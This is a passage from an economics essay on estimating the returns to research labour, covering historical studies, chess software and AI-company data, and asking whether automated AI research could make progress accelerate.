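Suppose technology has grown by 1 per cent a year and labour by 4 per cent, so that r is 0.25. A model with λ = 1 and φ = −3 fits this history exactly. In that model, researchers never duplicate one another's work, but problems get harder very quickly. A model with λ = 0.25 and φ = 0 fits just as well. In this one, duplication is severe, but adding a point to the technology index never gets harder. A model with λ = 0.5 and φ = −1 also fits exactly. Another century of growth at the same steady rates would not distinguish between the three models.

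Now suppose labour rises tenfold overnight and then goes back to growing by 4 per cent a year. The table shows how far technology gets ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed.

| λ | φ | Growth just before the jump | Growth just after | Lead after 10 years | Lead after 50 years | Eventual lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1% | 10% | 41% | 72% | 78% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1% | 3.2% | 18% | 54% | 78% |
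| 0.25 | 0 | 1% | 1.8% | 7% | 31% | 78% |

Research output immediately rises by a factor of 10, 3.2 or 1.8, depending on the model. The eventual lead is a factor of 10^0.25 = 1.78 in all three models because it depends only on r. The historical ratio is therefore enough to forecast the very long run, but forecasting the next decade also requires λ.

### Changes that would tell the models apart

A tenfold jump in labour would distinguish these models within a year or so, but real changes are usually much smaller, and productivity fluctuates for many other reasons. Suppose that labour doubles, and that other influences move measured growth by about one percentage point from year to year. Growth over the next five years would average 1.8 per cent if λ is 1 and 1.4 per cent if λ is 0.5. But the standard error of a five-year average would be about 0.45 points, slightly more than the 0.4-point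 gap between them.

A lasting change in the growth rate of labour would also distinguish the models, though slowly. If labour started growing by 8 per cent a year instead of 4, technology growth would eventually double from 1 to 2 per cent a year whatever the value of λ. It would reach 1.5 per cent after 14 years if λ is 1, after 27 years if λ is 0.5, and after 55 years if λ is 0.25. Few records are long enough to show the difference, and other conditions would probably change in the meantime.

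Comparing fields does not help if each has grown steadily. If λ and φ are the same in every field, technology grows twice as fast in a field whose labour grows twice as fast, so the comparison again gives only r. Comparison is more useful when one field suddenly gains researchers and a similar field does not, because the second field gives some idea of what would have happened in the first without the extra researchers.

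Lags also make the two effects hard to separate. Suppose that research takes five years to affect productivity. If labour grows by 4 per cent a year, this year's progress comes from a workforce about 18 per cent smaller than today's. Because that factor is constant, it is absorbed into δ, and nobody can detect the lag from data in which labour grows steadily. If labour suddenly doubled, an analyst who compared each year's progress with the same year's labour would at first see no effect and might conclude that λ is close to zero. Waiting longer allows for the lag, but it also gives harder problems time to bring growth back down, which again makes λ look too low.

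The reason labour changed also matters. If funders send people to a field because a breakthrough looks close, labour and progress will rise together even if the extra people contribute little. If a government instead adds researchers where progress has stalled, they will look less useful than they are. The usual remedy is an "instrument", something that changes the amount of research but affects progress in no other way. Erdil and colleagues looked for one for chess software but found none that had enough data and was clearly more plausible than assuming that the field's prospects did not affect the amount of research.

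### Natural experiments

Economists sometimes use a natural experiment instead of an instrument. This is an outside event that changes research for reasons unrelated to its prospects. Migration is the best-known source. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians moved to the United States. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2012) compared American mathematicians whose specialities overlapped with the newcomers' to those whose specialities did not. The first group became less productive, and the total output of existing American mathematicians fell. The newcomers' own work made up for the fall, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the newcomers had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

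Taken at face value, this would put λ close to zero, at least for papers in one country. But university posts and journal pages were limited, so the number of papers could hardly have risen in proportion to the number of mathematicians. The newcomers had also already been doing mathematics in the Soviet Union, so their move may not have increased the world's mathematical labour.

The economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger (2014) got a more encouraging result by studying Jewish chemists who fled Nazi Germany for the United States. They compared patenting by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because the émigrés attracted new researchers. Inventors who already worked in those fields did not become more productive.

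Calculating λ from this result also requires knowing how much research labour rose. If labour also rose by 31 per cent, λ is 1, but if it doubled, λ is only about 0.4. Some of the newcomers probably left other branches of chemistry, so chemistry as a whole may have gained less than the émigrés' fields did. The émigrés may also have been much better than average researchers, in which case a headcount would understate the increase in effective labour.

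Equipment can provide a natural experiment too. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a study by Helmers and Overman (2017) of the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces intense beams of light for experiments. After it was built, scientists nearby published more relative to British scientists elsewhere. The study is about equipment, but its design has a weakness that also affects studies of labour. If the machine drew people or funding away from scientists elsewhere, comparing the two groups overstates the gain to the field. Suppose that each group published 100 papers a year before the machine was built, and that the nearby group now publishes 120 while the distant one publishes 90. The nearby group has gained a third relative to the other, but total output has risen by only 5 per cent.

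Wartime research programmes are an imperfect test of the effect of labour. They expand fast and for reasons outside science, but they usually bring money, equipment and a clear goal along with the extra people, so the gain in output is not due to labour alone.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

Without a natural experiment, the simplest estimate of r is the ratio of growth rates that Forethought used for AI, which Erdil and colleagues call the naive method. From 1948 to 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent, which gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues got a similar value, 0.32, with a related method. They assumed that λ was 1, which implied that 1 − φ was about 3.1. If they had assumed that λ was 0.5, a value of 1 − φ about half as large would have fit the same trends.

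The naive method can fail badly in a young field, where growth is rarely steady. If a team of constant size writes a new program and doubles its efficiency in the first few years, labour growth is zero, so the ratio is infinite, although the true returns may be ordinary. For the chess engine Stockfish, efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and research input by 23 per cent, which gives an r of 2.4, but Erdil and colleagues got 0.825 when they fitted the whole path.

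In a feedback loop, the naive figure implies an explosion, while the fitted figure implies a slowdown. The fitted figure has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be slightly above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

### Regressions on series that rise together

A regression can in principle estimate λ and φ separately. Taking logarithms of the equation for the growth rate of A, δ L^λ A^(φ−1), gives

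log(growth rate of A) = log δ + λ log L − (1 − φ) log A

This is a straight-line relationship, so ordinary regression software can fit it. But technology has to rise in every period, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Erdil and colleagues could not use this method on American productivity, which fell between 1976 and 1983.

The more serious problem is that log L and log A rise together. If they were perfectly correlated, the regression could not separate their effects on growth. With a correlation of ρ, the effective number of observations for separating them falls by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). In the American data ρ is 0.974, so the factor is about 19, and 67 years of data are equivalent to only about three independent observations. The equation has three unknown constants, so no observations are left for estimating the noise. More frequent data would not help much if labour and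 productivity still moved together.

A regression on rising series can also find a relationship that does not exist. Two quantities that drift upwards for unrelated reasons usually look strongly correlated, and the relationship then appears significant in standard tests. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed 17 studies that compared these two theories of growth and found that many had not dealt with this problem. Among the studies that estimated how patents respond to research, three reported values of λ that were sometimes much smaller than 0.1, while others reported much larger values, some above 1. Ten times the labour gives 1.3 times the output if λ is 0.1 and 10 times if it is 1, so these studies do not settle how much extra labour raises output.

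The standard way to guard against a spurious relationship is to check whether the two series are cointegrated, meaning that they move together in the long run. If they are, a regression of log A on log L gives a meaningful slope. But in the semi-endogenous model that slope is λ/(1 − φ), so this method again recovers only the ratio, not λ itself. Herzer applied it to the United States and 19 other OECD countries from 1980 to 2014 and found strong support for semi-endogenous growth, whereas Ha and Howitt had found no such long-run relationship in earlier American data.

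Rearranging the growth equation, as Herzer does in a slightly different form, makes clear what would determine it:

log(growth rate of A) = log δ − (1 − φ)(log A − r log L)

The last bracket measures how far technology is above or below the level implied by its usual relationship with labour. How strongly growth responds to that gap gives φ, which together with r gives λ. Suppose technology in the earlier example is 10 per cent above that level. Growth should then fall from 1 per cent to 0.68 per cent if φ is −3, and to 0.91 per cent if φ is 0, a difference of less than a quarter of a percentage point.

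Errors in measuring productivity can easily produce a false signal of this size. If statisticians overestimate productivity in one year, measured productivity will then grow slowly as the error disappears. In a regression, this may look like problems getting harder very quickly, which makes the estimate of φ too low and, for a given r, the estimate of λ too high. A recession can have a similar effect, because productivity often falls and recovers for reasons unrelated to research.

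Herzer also criticises the use of research data with missing years interpolated from the years on either side. Interpolation removes the sudden changes in labour that an economist most needs to estimate λ.

### Models that allow for luck

The deterministic equation implies that the same research always produces the same progress. Erdil and colleagues add random variation and then ask which values of the exponents make the recorded history most probable. In simplified form, their model is

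change in A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) δ × (total of L^λ over the period) + luck

A model can assume that each unit of research has its own luck, so that good and bad results partly cancel in a large workforce, or that everyone who works at the same time shares the same luck. Erdil and colleagues report that this choice can change the estimates substantially, and theory gives little guidance on which to use.

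For American productivity, their best fit has λ = 1.33 and φ = −4.4. The standard error of λ is 0.82, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.3 to 2.9. At the lower end, ten times as many researchers would halve output, and at the upper end they would multiply it by more than 800. By contrast, the estimate of r is fairly precise, at 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.06, provided that λ is positive.

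The data do not rule out a λ of zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who believes growth in research labour drove American productivity must have other reasons for believing it. The same estimates are also compatible with output exactly proportional to labour, so they do not show that researchers achieved nothing. The data contain only three observations' worth of information, which is too little to distinguish the two possibilities.

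#### Chess software

The Stockfish estimates are much more precise because research input and efficiency did not rise in step. Erdil and colleagues converted the engine's playing strength into efficiency, using developers' figures on how much stronger it becomes on faster hardware. They had 255 observations. They measured research input by the number of tests a day on Fishtest, the system that developers use to try out proposed changes.

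The estimate of λ is 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, and the estimate of φ is about 0.52. Ten times as many tests would therefore multiply progress by about 2.5, with a 95 per cent range of 1.7 to 3.5. This is clearly less than the tenfold increase the linear rule predicts, but it is the effect of more computer tests, not more people. Developers might run ten times as many tests by trying many weak ideas, so output could still be proportional to the number of good programmers.

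Erdil and colleagues also fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the record and compared its predictions for the rest with those of a model in which research input had no effect. The model with research input gave the later data a probability about 16 times as high, which is moderate evidence that testing matters. They chose the cut-off so that the jump of 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks, fell in the earlier part. Otherwise the result would have depended mostly on which model happened to allow for a large jump. They did not report how well a model with λ fixed at 1 would have predicted the later data.

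#### Four fields with very little data

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over a period of years. They counted the authors who published on each subject. They then used a Bayesian method, which starts from a broad range of possible values and narrows it with the data. Their starting distribution for λ had a median of 1, with 90 per cent of the probability between about 0.08 and 13.

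| Field | Time for efficiency to double | λ: median and 90 per cent interval | r: median and 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| SAT solvers (programs for logical problems) | 2 years | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
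| Linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The estimates of λ provide little evidence about whether research output rises faster than labour. The medians are all above 1, but each interval includes both 0.5 and 1. For computer vision, ten times as many authors would double output at the lower end of the interval and multiply it by about a million at the upper end. The data narrowed the range of plausible values for r much more, especially for computer vision, where the upper end of the interval is only three times the lower end.

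Some of the inputs were also rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers combines the usual doubling time for hardware with a claim that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. The author count includes anyone who published on the subject, whether or not they tried to make the software more efficient. Erdil and colleagues add that with one observation per field, the results depend on the starting assumptions and nobody can check whether the model fits.

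### Averages over many studies

A meta-analysis combines estimates from many studies in the hope that their errors will cancel. *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) did this for φ and found an average of around 0.8. It found no evidence of publication bias, which arises when journals prefer statistically significant results. Estimates tended to be lower in studies that covered only rich economies, used regional data, or measured existing knowledge by something other than the stock of patents. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), reported a confidence interval that extended above 1, so the average did not firmly exclude 1, the value Romer had assumed.

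Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, did the same for λ and found an average of only about 0.2. This implies that ten times the research resources would raise output by about 60 per cent, and a hundred times would raise it 2.5-fold. They found some evidence of publication bias. Estimates of λ were higher in studies that measured resources by labour, took account of international links, or used instrumental variables, and lower in those that measured resources by population or covered only rich countries.

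These averages are hard to reconcile with American productivity growth. If λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.8, r is 1, so research input that grew by 5.15 per cent a year should have raised productivity at the same rate. Productivity actually grew by 1.41 per cent a year. At least one of the averages must be wrong for American productivity, even if both are right for some other measure of knowledge.

The use of patent data probably explains much of the conflict. Many studies regress the number of new patents on the stock of existing ones, but the stock is the sum of past new patents. If new patents grow steadily, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and the estimate of φ can easily be close to 1 even if existing inventions do not help researchers produce new ones. That error also distorts the estimate of λ. In steady growth λ equals (1 − φ) g_A/g_L, so if patents and research labour both grow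 by 4 per cent a year, an estimate of 0.95 for φ implies a λ of only 0.05.

Patents also seem to be a poor measure of the knowledge that raises living standards. Herzer calculated that the American stock of patent applications grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1980 to 2014. In a standard growth model, that should have raised output per worker by 4.3 per cent a year, but the actual rise was 1.6 per cent.

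Random errors in measuring research input would also tend to make estimates of λ too low, because they weaken the measured relationship between input and output. The higher estimates from studies that use instrumental variables fit this explanation, since a good instrument corrects for some of that error. Publication bias probably raises the published estimates, because larger estimates are more likely to be statistically significant. It is unclear which effect is stronger.

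Besiroglu and colleagues did their own survey of published estimates and chose 0.4 for λ and 0.5 for φ. Both 0.2 and 0.4 are far below 1, which is some evidence against the linear rule. But the number of studies should not add much confidence, because most of them face the same obstacle, and averaging reduces only the errors that differ between studies.

### A test that forecasters could use

A forecaster testing the linear rule should choose the measure of output before fitting any model. Wagner-Döbler's results for nineteenth-century mathematics depended on what he counted, so a forecaster who chose the measure afterwards could support almost any conclusion. The measure of labour and the lag between research and results should be chosen in advance for the same reason.

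The next step is to fit several rules to the early part of the record and compare their predictions for the rest. These should include a trend that ignores labour, the linear rule, a power law with λ free to vary, and a rule with a ceiling. Labour must depart from its earlier trend in the later period. If technology keeps growing by 1 per cent and labour by 4 per cent, the three models at the start of this section make identical predictions, and the test cannot distinguish between them. A field that lost much of its funding would be as useful for this test as one that gained funding.

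The forecaster should then turn the uncertainty about λ into a range for the forecast. For Stockfish, the 95 per cent interval for λ runs from 0.24 to 0.55, which implies that a hundred times as many tests would multiply progress by anything from 3 to 12. The range should also cover different assumptions about luck and lags, because the interval from any one model is calculated as if that model's assumptions were certain.

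Forecasters should also state how far their forecast goes beyond the labour changes in the data. American research input rose nearly 30-fold between 1948 and 2014, but almost all of that rise happened in step with productivity, so it provides little evidence about λ and little support for a forecast about a tenfold increase. Judging from the correlation between the two series, research input typically differed by only about 25 per cent from the level predicted from productivity. On a logarithmic scale, a sudden tenfold increase is about ten times as large as that typical difference, and a hundredfold increase is about twenty times as large.

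## What do data from AI research show?

AI companies have increased their staff and computing power several-fold within a few years, and their software has improved much faster than productivity in any economy. Because staff, computing power and software have again grown together, these data are not a good test of the linear rule, and most of the estimates are of r, the returns to research, rather than λ. The estimates of r range from well below 1 to well above it. If r is above 1, AI systems doing AI research would make progress accelerate.

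### Estimates that count only researchers

Forethought concluded in March 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months. This was a compromise between two estimates for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The computation needed to train a model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, and the cost of running one about every four months. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also contributed to the fall in running costs.

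Forethought estimated r from fields where researchers at Epoch AI had compared progress with the size of the workforce, not from the six-month figure, which describes only output. The main field was computer vision, where the researchers had put r at 1.4. Forethought added a rougher estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm had become 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees had grown by about 7 per cent a year, which puts r near 4. Forethought called the assumptions behind this estimate questionable and warned readers to treat it with particular caution.

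Forethought then adjusted for gains that these estimates miss. More efficient training also lets a company build more capable models, and further work on a model after its main training multiplies the gains. Each of these could double r, so Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4. But all the data came from years when researchers had growing amounts of compute, so Forethought lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a future in which compute stays fixed.

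Davidson has described a similar series of adjustments, which leads to the median of 1.2 that he and Houlden use.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training add to the gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer find easy improvements by moving to larger computers | 1.7 |
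| Returns fall as software approaches its physical limits | 1.2 |

Most of these steps are judgments. For the second row, small-scale experiments implied a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity implied 2.5, and Davidson chose 2. The drop from 3 to 1.7 has some basis in data. Image-recognition software doubled in efficiency every 9 months by one measure, but only every 16 months when researchers held the standard of performance fixed. Without the two upward adjustments, r would be about 0.6 even before the final step. The case for an r above 1 therefore depends heavily on how much more a capable model contributes than one that is only cheaper.

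### Counting compute as an input

Two researchers at Epoch AI later tried a calculation with compute as well as people. They used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. For output, they used an estimate that language models needed about a third as much training computation each year as the year before to reach the same performance. As continuous annual growth rates, these are 1.3 for compute spending, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency.

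The two inputs also need weights. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives compute a share of 59 per cent. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raised it to about 75 per cent. The Epoch researchers settled on two-thirds. The returns to research are then

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

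This is the return when staff and compute grow together. If AI systems multiply labour while compute stays fixed, only a third of the weighted input grows, so the return falls to about 0.32. A forecaster who ignored compute would divide 1.1 by 0.85 and get 1.3.

The same growth rates therefore imply an explosion, a result close to the threshold, or a rapid slowdown, depending on the calculation. Counting only staff attributes all the progress to researchers, including any that came from compute growing 3.7-fold each year. The fixed-compute calculation attributes a third of the progress to them. Labour would need a weight of about 84 per cent for the result of that calculation to reach 1.

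A spending share is a good weight only if the company buys the mix of inputs that produces the most research for its money. Even then, if better software also lets the company run more useful experiments on the same chips, the relevant figure is 0.96, not 0.32.

The Epoch researchers also doubted their measure of input. OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other companies, whose staff and compute the calculation omits. Academic resources have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. The researchers had only an average growth rate for output, which could hide an acceleration after companies introduced models that reason at length before answering.

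### How much of the progress comes from labour?

Ryan Greenblatt made a similar calculation for language-model research using his own estimates. He thought that software efficiency rose about 3.5-fold a year, compute fourfold and quality-adjusted labour twofold. To allow for duplication, he raised the labour figure to the power of 0.7, which gives about 1.6.

Greenblatt gave labour a larger weight than Epoch's researchers had. He estimated, from informal polls and his own guesses, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted. This implies a weight of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labour. With Epoch's weights, the same cut would make them 4.6 times slower.

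Greenblatt first calculated that doubling labour would multiply progress by 2.3, more than the factor of 2 needed for an explosion. A reader then noticed that the answer depended on the period over which he measured progress. The reader corrected the formula and got 0.9, or 0.99 if efficiency rose fourfold a year, on a measure where the threshold for an explosion is 1. Greenblatt accepted the correction.

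Davidson, however, thought that doubling the efficiency of algorithms was worth about two doublings of labour, because it makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. That assumption doubles the result to 1.8. The next table repeats the calculations for different weights on labour, with compute fixed from the moment AI takes over the research.

| Weight of labour | Epoch's growth rates | Greenblatt's growth rates | Greenblatt's, with each efficiency doubling worth two doublings of labour |
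|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 1.53 | 3.07 |
| 1 (compute ignored) | 1.29 | 2.67 | 5.33 |

Allowing for more duplication by lowering the exponent λ makes extra AI copies less useful but can make the estimated feedback stronger. Davidson said he would now use about 0.4 instead of 0.7, although he knew of little evidence for any particular value. In Greenblatt's calculation, the lower value raises the result from 0.9 to 1.04. Past labour growth came mostly from hiring, so if duplication was severe, a smaller amount of effective labour produced the same progress. AI labour can come partly as faster thinking, which causes no extra duplication.

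Greenblatt judged the exponent from intuition about AI companies, not from measurements. He found 0.4 implausible as a general rule, because it means that 1,000 engineers achieve no more than one engineer working 16 times as fast. He found it more reasonable that 1,000 engineers might match 100 who work 2.5 times as fast, which also follows from an exponent of 0.4. For changes near a company's present size, he guessed about 0.55.

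In early 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, considered whether an explosion might already have begun. He could not rule out that AI had already doubled the pace of research at the leading company, or that r was 1.6. He combined these two values, for which Forethought's online model predicts that the company's research labour will grow almost a thousandfold in a year and a millionfold in 19 months.

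In that model, r already includes the weight of labour when compute is fixed. Kwa took his value of 1.6 for r from the range of Epoch's estimates, which do not include that weight. An r of 1.6 requires an Epoch estimate of about 2.7 if labour's weight is 0.6, or 4.8 if it is one-third. Kwa presented his scenario as one that nobody could rule out, and his own median estimate of the current speed-up was below 2.

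### How fast is AI software improving?

Estimates of output differ as much as the weights do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists estimates of annual efficiency gains, including threefold for the main phase of training and 3.5-fold or tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With Epoch's figures for OpenAI's inputs, using the tenfold estimate instead of the threefold one would raise r from 0.96 to 2.0, or from 0.32 to 0.67 with compute fixed.

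One forecaster used nearly the same growth rates for OpenAI's staff and compute, together with a tenfold gain in efficiency, and got an r between 1.8 (with all the weight on compute) and 2.8 (with all the weight on labour). He did not conclude that an explosion was coming. He argued that writing code for experiments is of little use without the compute to run them, but that skill at choosing experiments may keep its value. Researchers he and his colleagues surveyed guessed that progress would be 3.7 times as fast if median skill at choosing experiments were replaced with the best in the field.

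Some of the measured progress may also depend on larger computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that algorithms for the main phase of training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new methods help only models above a certain size, a company with fixed compute could discover them and be unable to use them. However, companies may have developed methods for large models because they expected to have larger computers, and researchers with fixed compute could look for other improvements instead. The historical data do not show which explanation is correct, and only the first implies that software progress stops when compute stops growing.

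### When AI writes more of the code

AI tools have recently increased some kinds of work very quickly, without a similar rise in the number of people. This could provide the sudden increase in labour that historical data lack, but it is hard to measure how much labour the tools have added.

A programmer who replied to Kwa used to spend about 2 per cent of the working month writing some 50 software tests. A new tool can generate a million such tests a month, which would take 400 months to write by hand. The programmer estimated that the tool raised productivity by about 2 per cent. An analyst who counted tests would conclude that labour had risen several hundredfold with almost no effect on output.

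*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that set its developers a target of doubling their output with AI. The study measured pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The number per developer had nearly doubled in April 2026, ten months after the company announced the target. The extra pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the increase did not come from dividing the same work into smaller pieces. Working on more days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

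Other developers had to review all these changes, and this soon became a bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated tools took over much of the checking, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. If the company had kept its old standard of human review, output would probably have risen less.

The study does not give a value for λ, because nobody knows how much effective labour AI added. A doubling of output fits the linear rule if AI doubled effective labour, but implies a λ of 0.5 if AI quadrupled it. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so those who used it most may have differed from the rest in other ways. A company's pull requests also measure software development, not the discovery of new ideas.

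Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. If activity measured labour and releases measured research output, λ would be about 0.25. But activity can rise much faster than useful labour, as it did for the programmer with the million tests. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, so the number of releases may understate the gain in output.

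#### Anthropic's measurements of its own research

Data on AI research come mainly from the companies that do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems, and concludes that this is speeding up its work. Between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of lines of code each engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold.

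In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. The company found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

If lines of code measured research labour, an eightfold rise without a doubling of progress would imply a λ below about a third, unless problems had become much harder. The 26 per cent figure suggests a far smaller rise in labour. If people did as much research as before and Claude's share was all extra, total research labour would be 1.35 times its earlier level. Progress would then be 35 per cent faster under the linear rule and 16 per cent faster with a λ of 0.5, so the absence of a doubling is consistent with both. If Claude instead took over work that people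 would otherwise have done, the increase in labour could be smaller still, depending on what those people did with their time. Anthropic's staff and compute were also changing, which makes any effect of AI labour even harder to isolate.

The feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself even if no acceleration is visible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with a "reproduction number", like the one used for epidemics, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In this model, the number can rise above 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can be fast while the number is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's median values illustrate the first case. Each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the last, a change that would be almost invisible over a few doublings.

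### What does each improvement in AI add to research?

It may be possible to estimate the feedback before it produces an acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors measure AI capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate how much extra research effort a one-point improvement must provide for the next point to follow just as quickly.

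With training compute fixed, raising the index by one point takes about 15 per cent more software efficiency. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes r equal to 1. A 15 per cent gain in efficiency therefore takes 15 per cent more research effort. Acceleration sustains itself only if each new point on the index raises research effort by more than 15 per cent.

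Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the actual increase by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, too little for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and his co-authors think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true value even further below the threshold.

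Reasonable changes to the assumptions can move the result in either direction. The fourfold gain applies to people's work, which is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third, total effort rises only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point. But if software efficiency has risen tenfold a year instead of threefold, r is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent figure.

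Research effort may also be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would lower the estimate of r and raise the threshold again. The size of these effects depends on how large that share has become, and the companies have not published enough about their spending for outsiders to calculate them.

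In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors described the calibration as "very loose" and said the most uncertain link was the effect of better AI on the pace of research. According to the paper, this effect is probably increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over 16 points may understate what the latest point contributed.

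None of this determines λ, because the extra research effort comes partly from more capable AI and partly from running more of it, and the calculation combines both with the growing difficulty of research. A company would still need a separate estimate of λ to know how much it would gain from ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality.

### Experiments with researchers and compute

Random assignment could provide such an estimate, because promising projects would no longer tend to get more people and chips. Epoch's researchers proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest randomly varying both labour and compute, but expect this to be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

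The next table shows why all three comparisons are useful. Each column gives the factor by which progress would speed up under a different assumption.

| What doubles | Compute has a weight of two-thirds, no duplication | Same weights, with duplication (λ = 0.6) | Equal weights, inputs hard to substitute (σ = 0.5), no duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1.26 | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| Compute | 1.59 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
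| Both | 2 | 1.52 | 2 |

Doubling only the researchers gives a gain of 15 to 33 per cent in all three columns, so the columns would be hard to tell apart from that result alone. Doubling both inputs makes the duplication visible. In the last column, doubling both also gives more than the product of the two separate gains, 1.78, which suggests that a shortage of either input limits what the other can contribute. Managers would be guessing, however, and few have seen their staff double while everything else stayed the same.

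AI agents can replace people in these experiments at lower cost, and they also allow much larger changes in labour. If teams with identical resources typically differ in their results by a factor of two, an experiment that doubles team size would need about 32 teams of each size to distinguish a λ of 1 from a λ of 0.5. An experiment that increases team size tenfold would need three of each size.

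Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time. The larger groups would use up the easy improvements sooner, so their results would reflect the difficulty of the remaining improvements as well as duplication. Holding the total amount of work constant would avoid this. For example, ten agents could work for ten days and 100 agents for one day, with ten times as many chips for the larger group so that both use the same total compute. Under the linear rule, both groups should get equally far, however quickly the problem gets harder. If λ is 0.5, the larger group would complete only about a third as much effective research as the smaller one.

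The larger group might also fall behind because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers could use the agents' records to help distinguish this delay from duplication, by checking how often agents repeated one another's experiments and how long they waited. In September 2026 Cunningham and his co-authors still listed randomised experiments, with people or AI agents, among the evidence they wanted AI companies to produce.

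The choice of problem would affect the answer. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, recent AI models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Agents might therefore divide optimisation work well and debugging work badly. Some problems also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of its hardware's capacity, no team can make it more than twice as fast on that hardware. Once the smaller teams reached that limit, adding agents would appear to achieve nothing, even if the agents worked together perfectly.
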